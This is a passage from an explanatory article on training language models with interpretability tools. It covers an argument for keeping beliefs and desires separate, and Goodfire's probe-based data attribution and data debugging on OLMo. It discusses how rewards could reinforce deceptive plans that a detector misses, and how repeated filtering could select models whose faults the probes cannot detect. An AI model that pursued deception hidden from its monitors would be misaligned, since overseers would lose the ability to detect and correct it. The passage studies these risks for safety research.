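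Byrnes agrees with the objection as it applies to language models but thinks a different kind of AI might avoid it. People feel distress when they believe a distant friend is suffering, even if they see and hear nothing, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to the content of a learned belief, much as a probe does. That distress doesn't usually teach people to stop noticing that their friends are suffering. Byrnes suggests that this is because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Rewards change what people want, while beliefs change when predictions prove wrong, so the reward signal doesn't directly distort the beliefs it depends on.

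Language models have no such separation, so the argument supports studying other designs but does not defend Goodfire's experiments. Byrnes also corrected the argument in February 2026. Suppose an AI already has two deceptive plans, only one of which would trigger a detector. Rewards would not create the undetected plan, but they would reinforce it if the AI happened to try it. The evidence for the argument is an analogy with people, whose compassion is far from reliable. One reader suggested testing the idea in language models by using gradient routing to let rewards change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody yet knows whether such weights exist or how to create them without making the model less capable.

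### Using the reading to choose data

Developers can also use interpretability to decide what to train on, without making it part of the loss or the reward. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (April 2026), researchers studied a version of OLMo 2 that had begun to comply with some harmful requests during training on pairs of better and worse answers. They used probes to find the examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the behaviour.

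Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) moves this step ahead of training. It predicts which behaviours a set of preferred answers will strengthen or weaken, and traces them to particular examples so that developers can change the data. Goodfire tested this on the Olmo family, whose data and training methods are public. Ai2, which develops Olmo, says this openness lets researchers isolate the effect of each training choice by experiment instead of guessing afterwards.

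Like patterning, these methods change what the network is taught, so it is less likely to learn to work around them. They also create less pressure towards faults the probes miss than rewarding a model at every step does. That pressure returns if developers keep filtering the data and retraining until the probes find no problems, because the developers may then select a model whose faults the probes can't detect.
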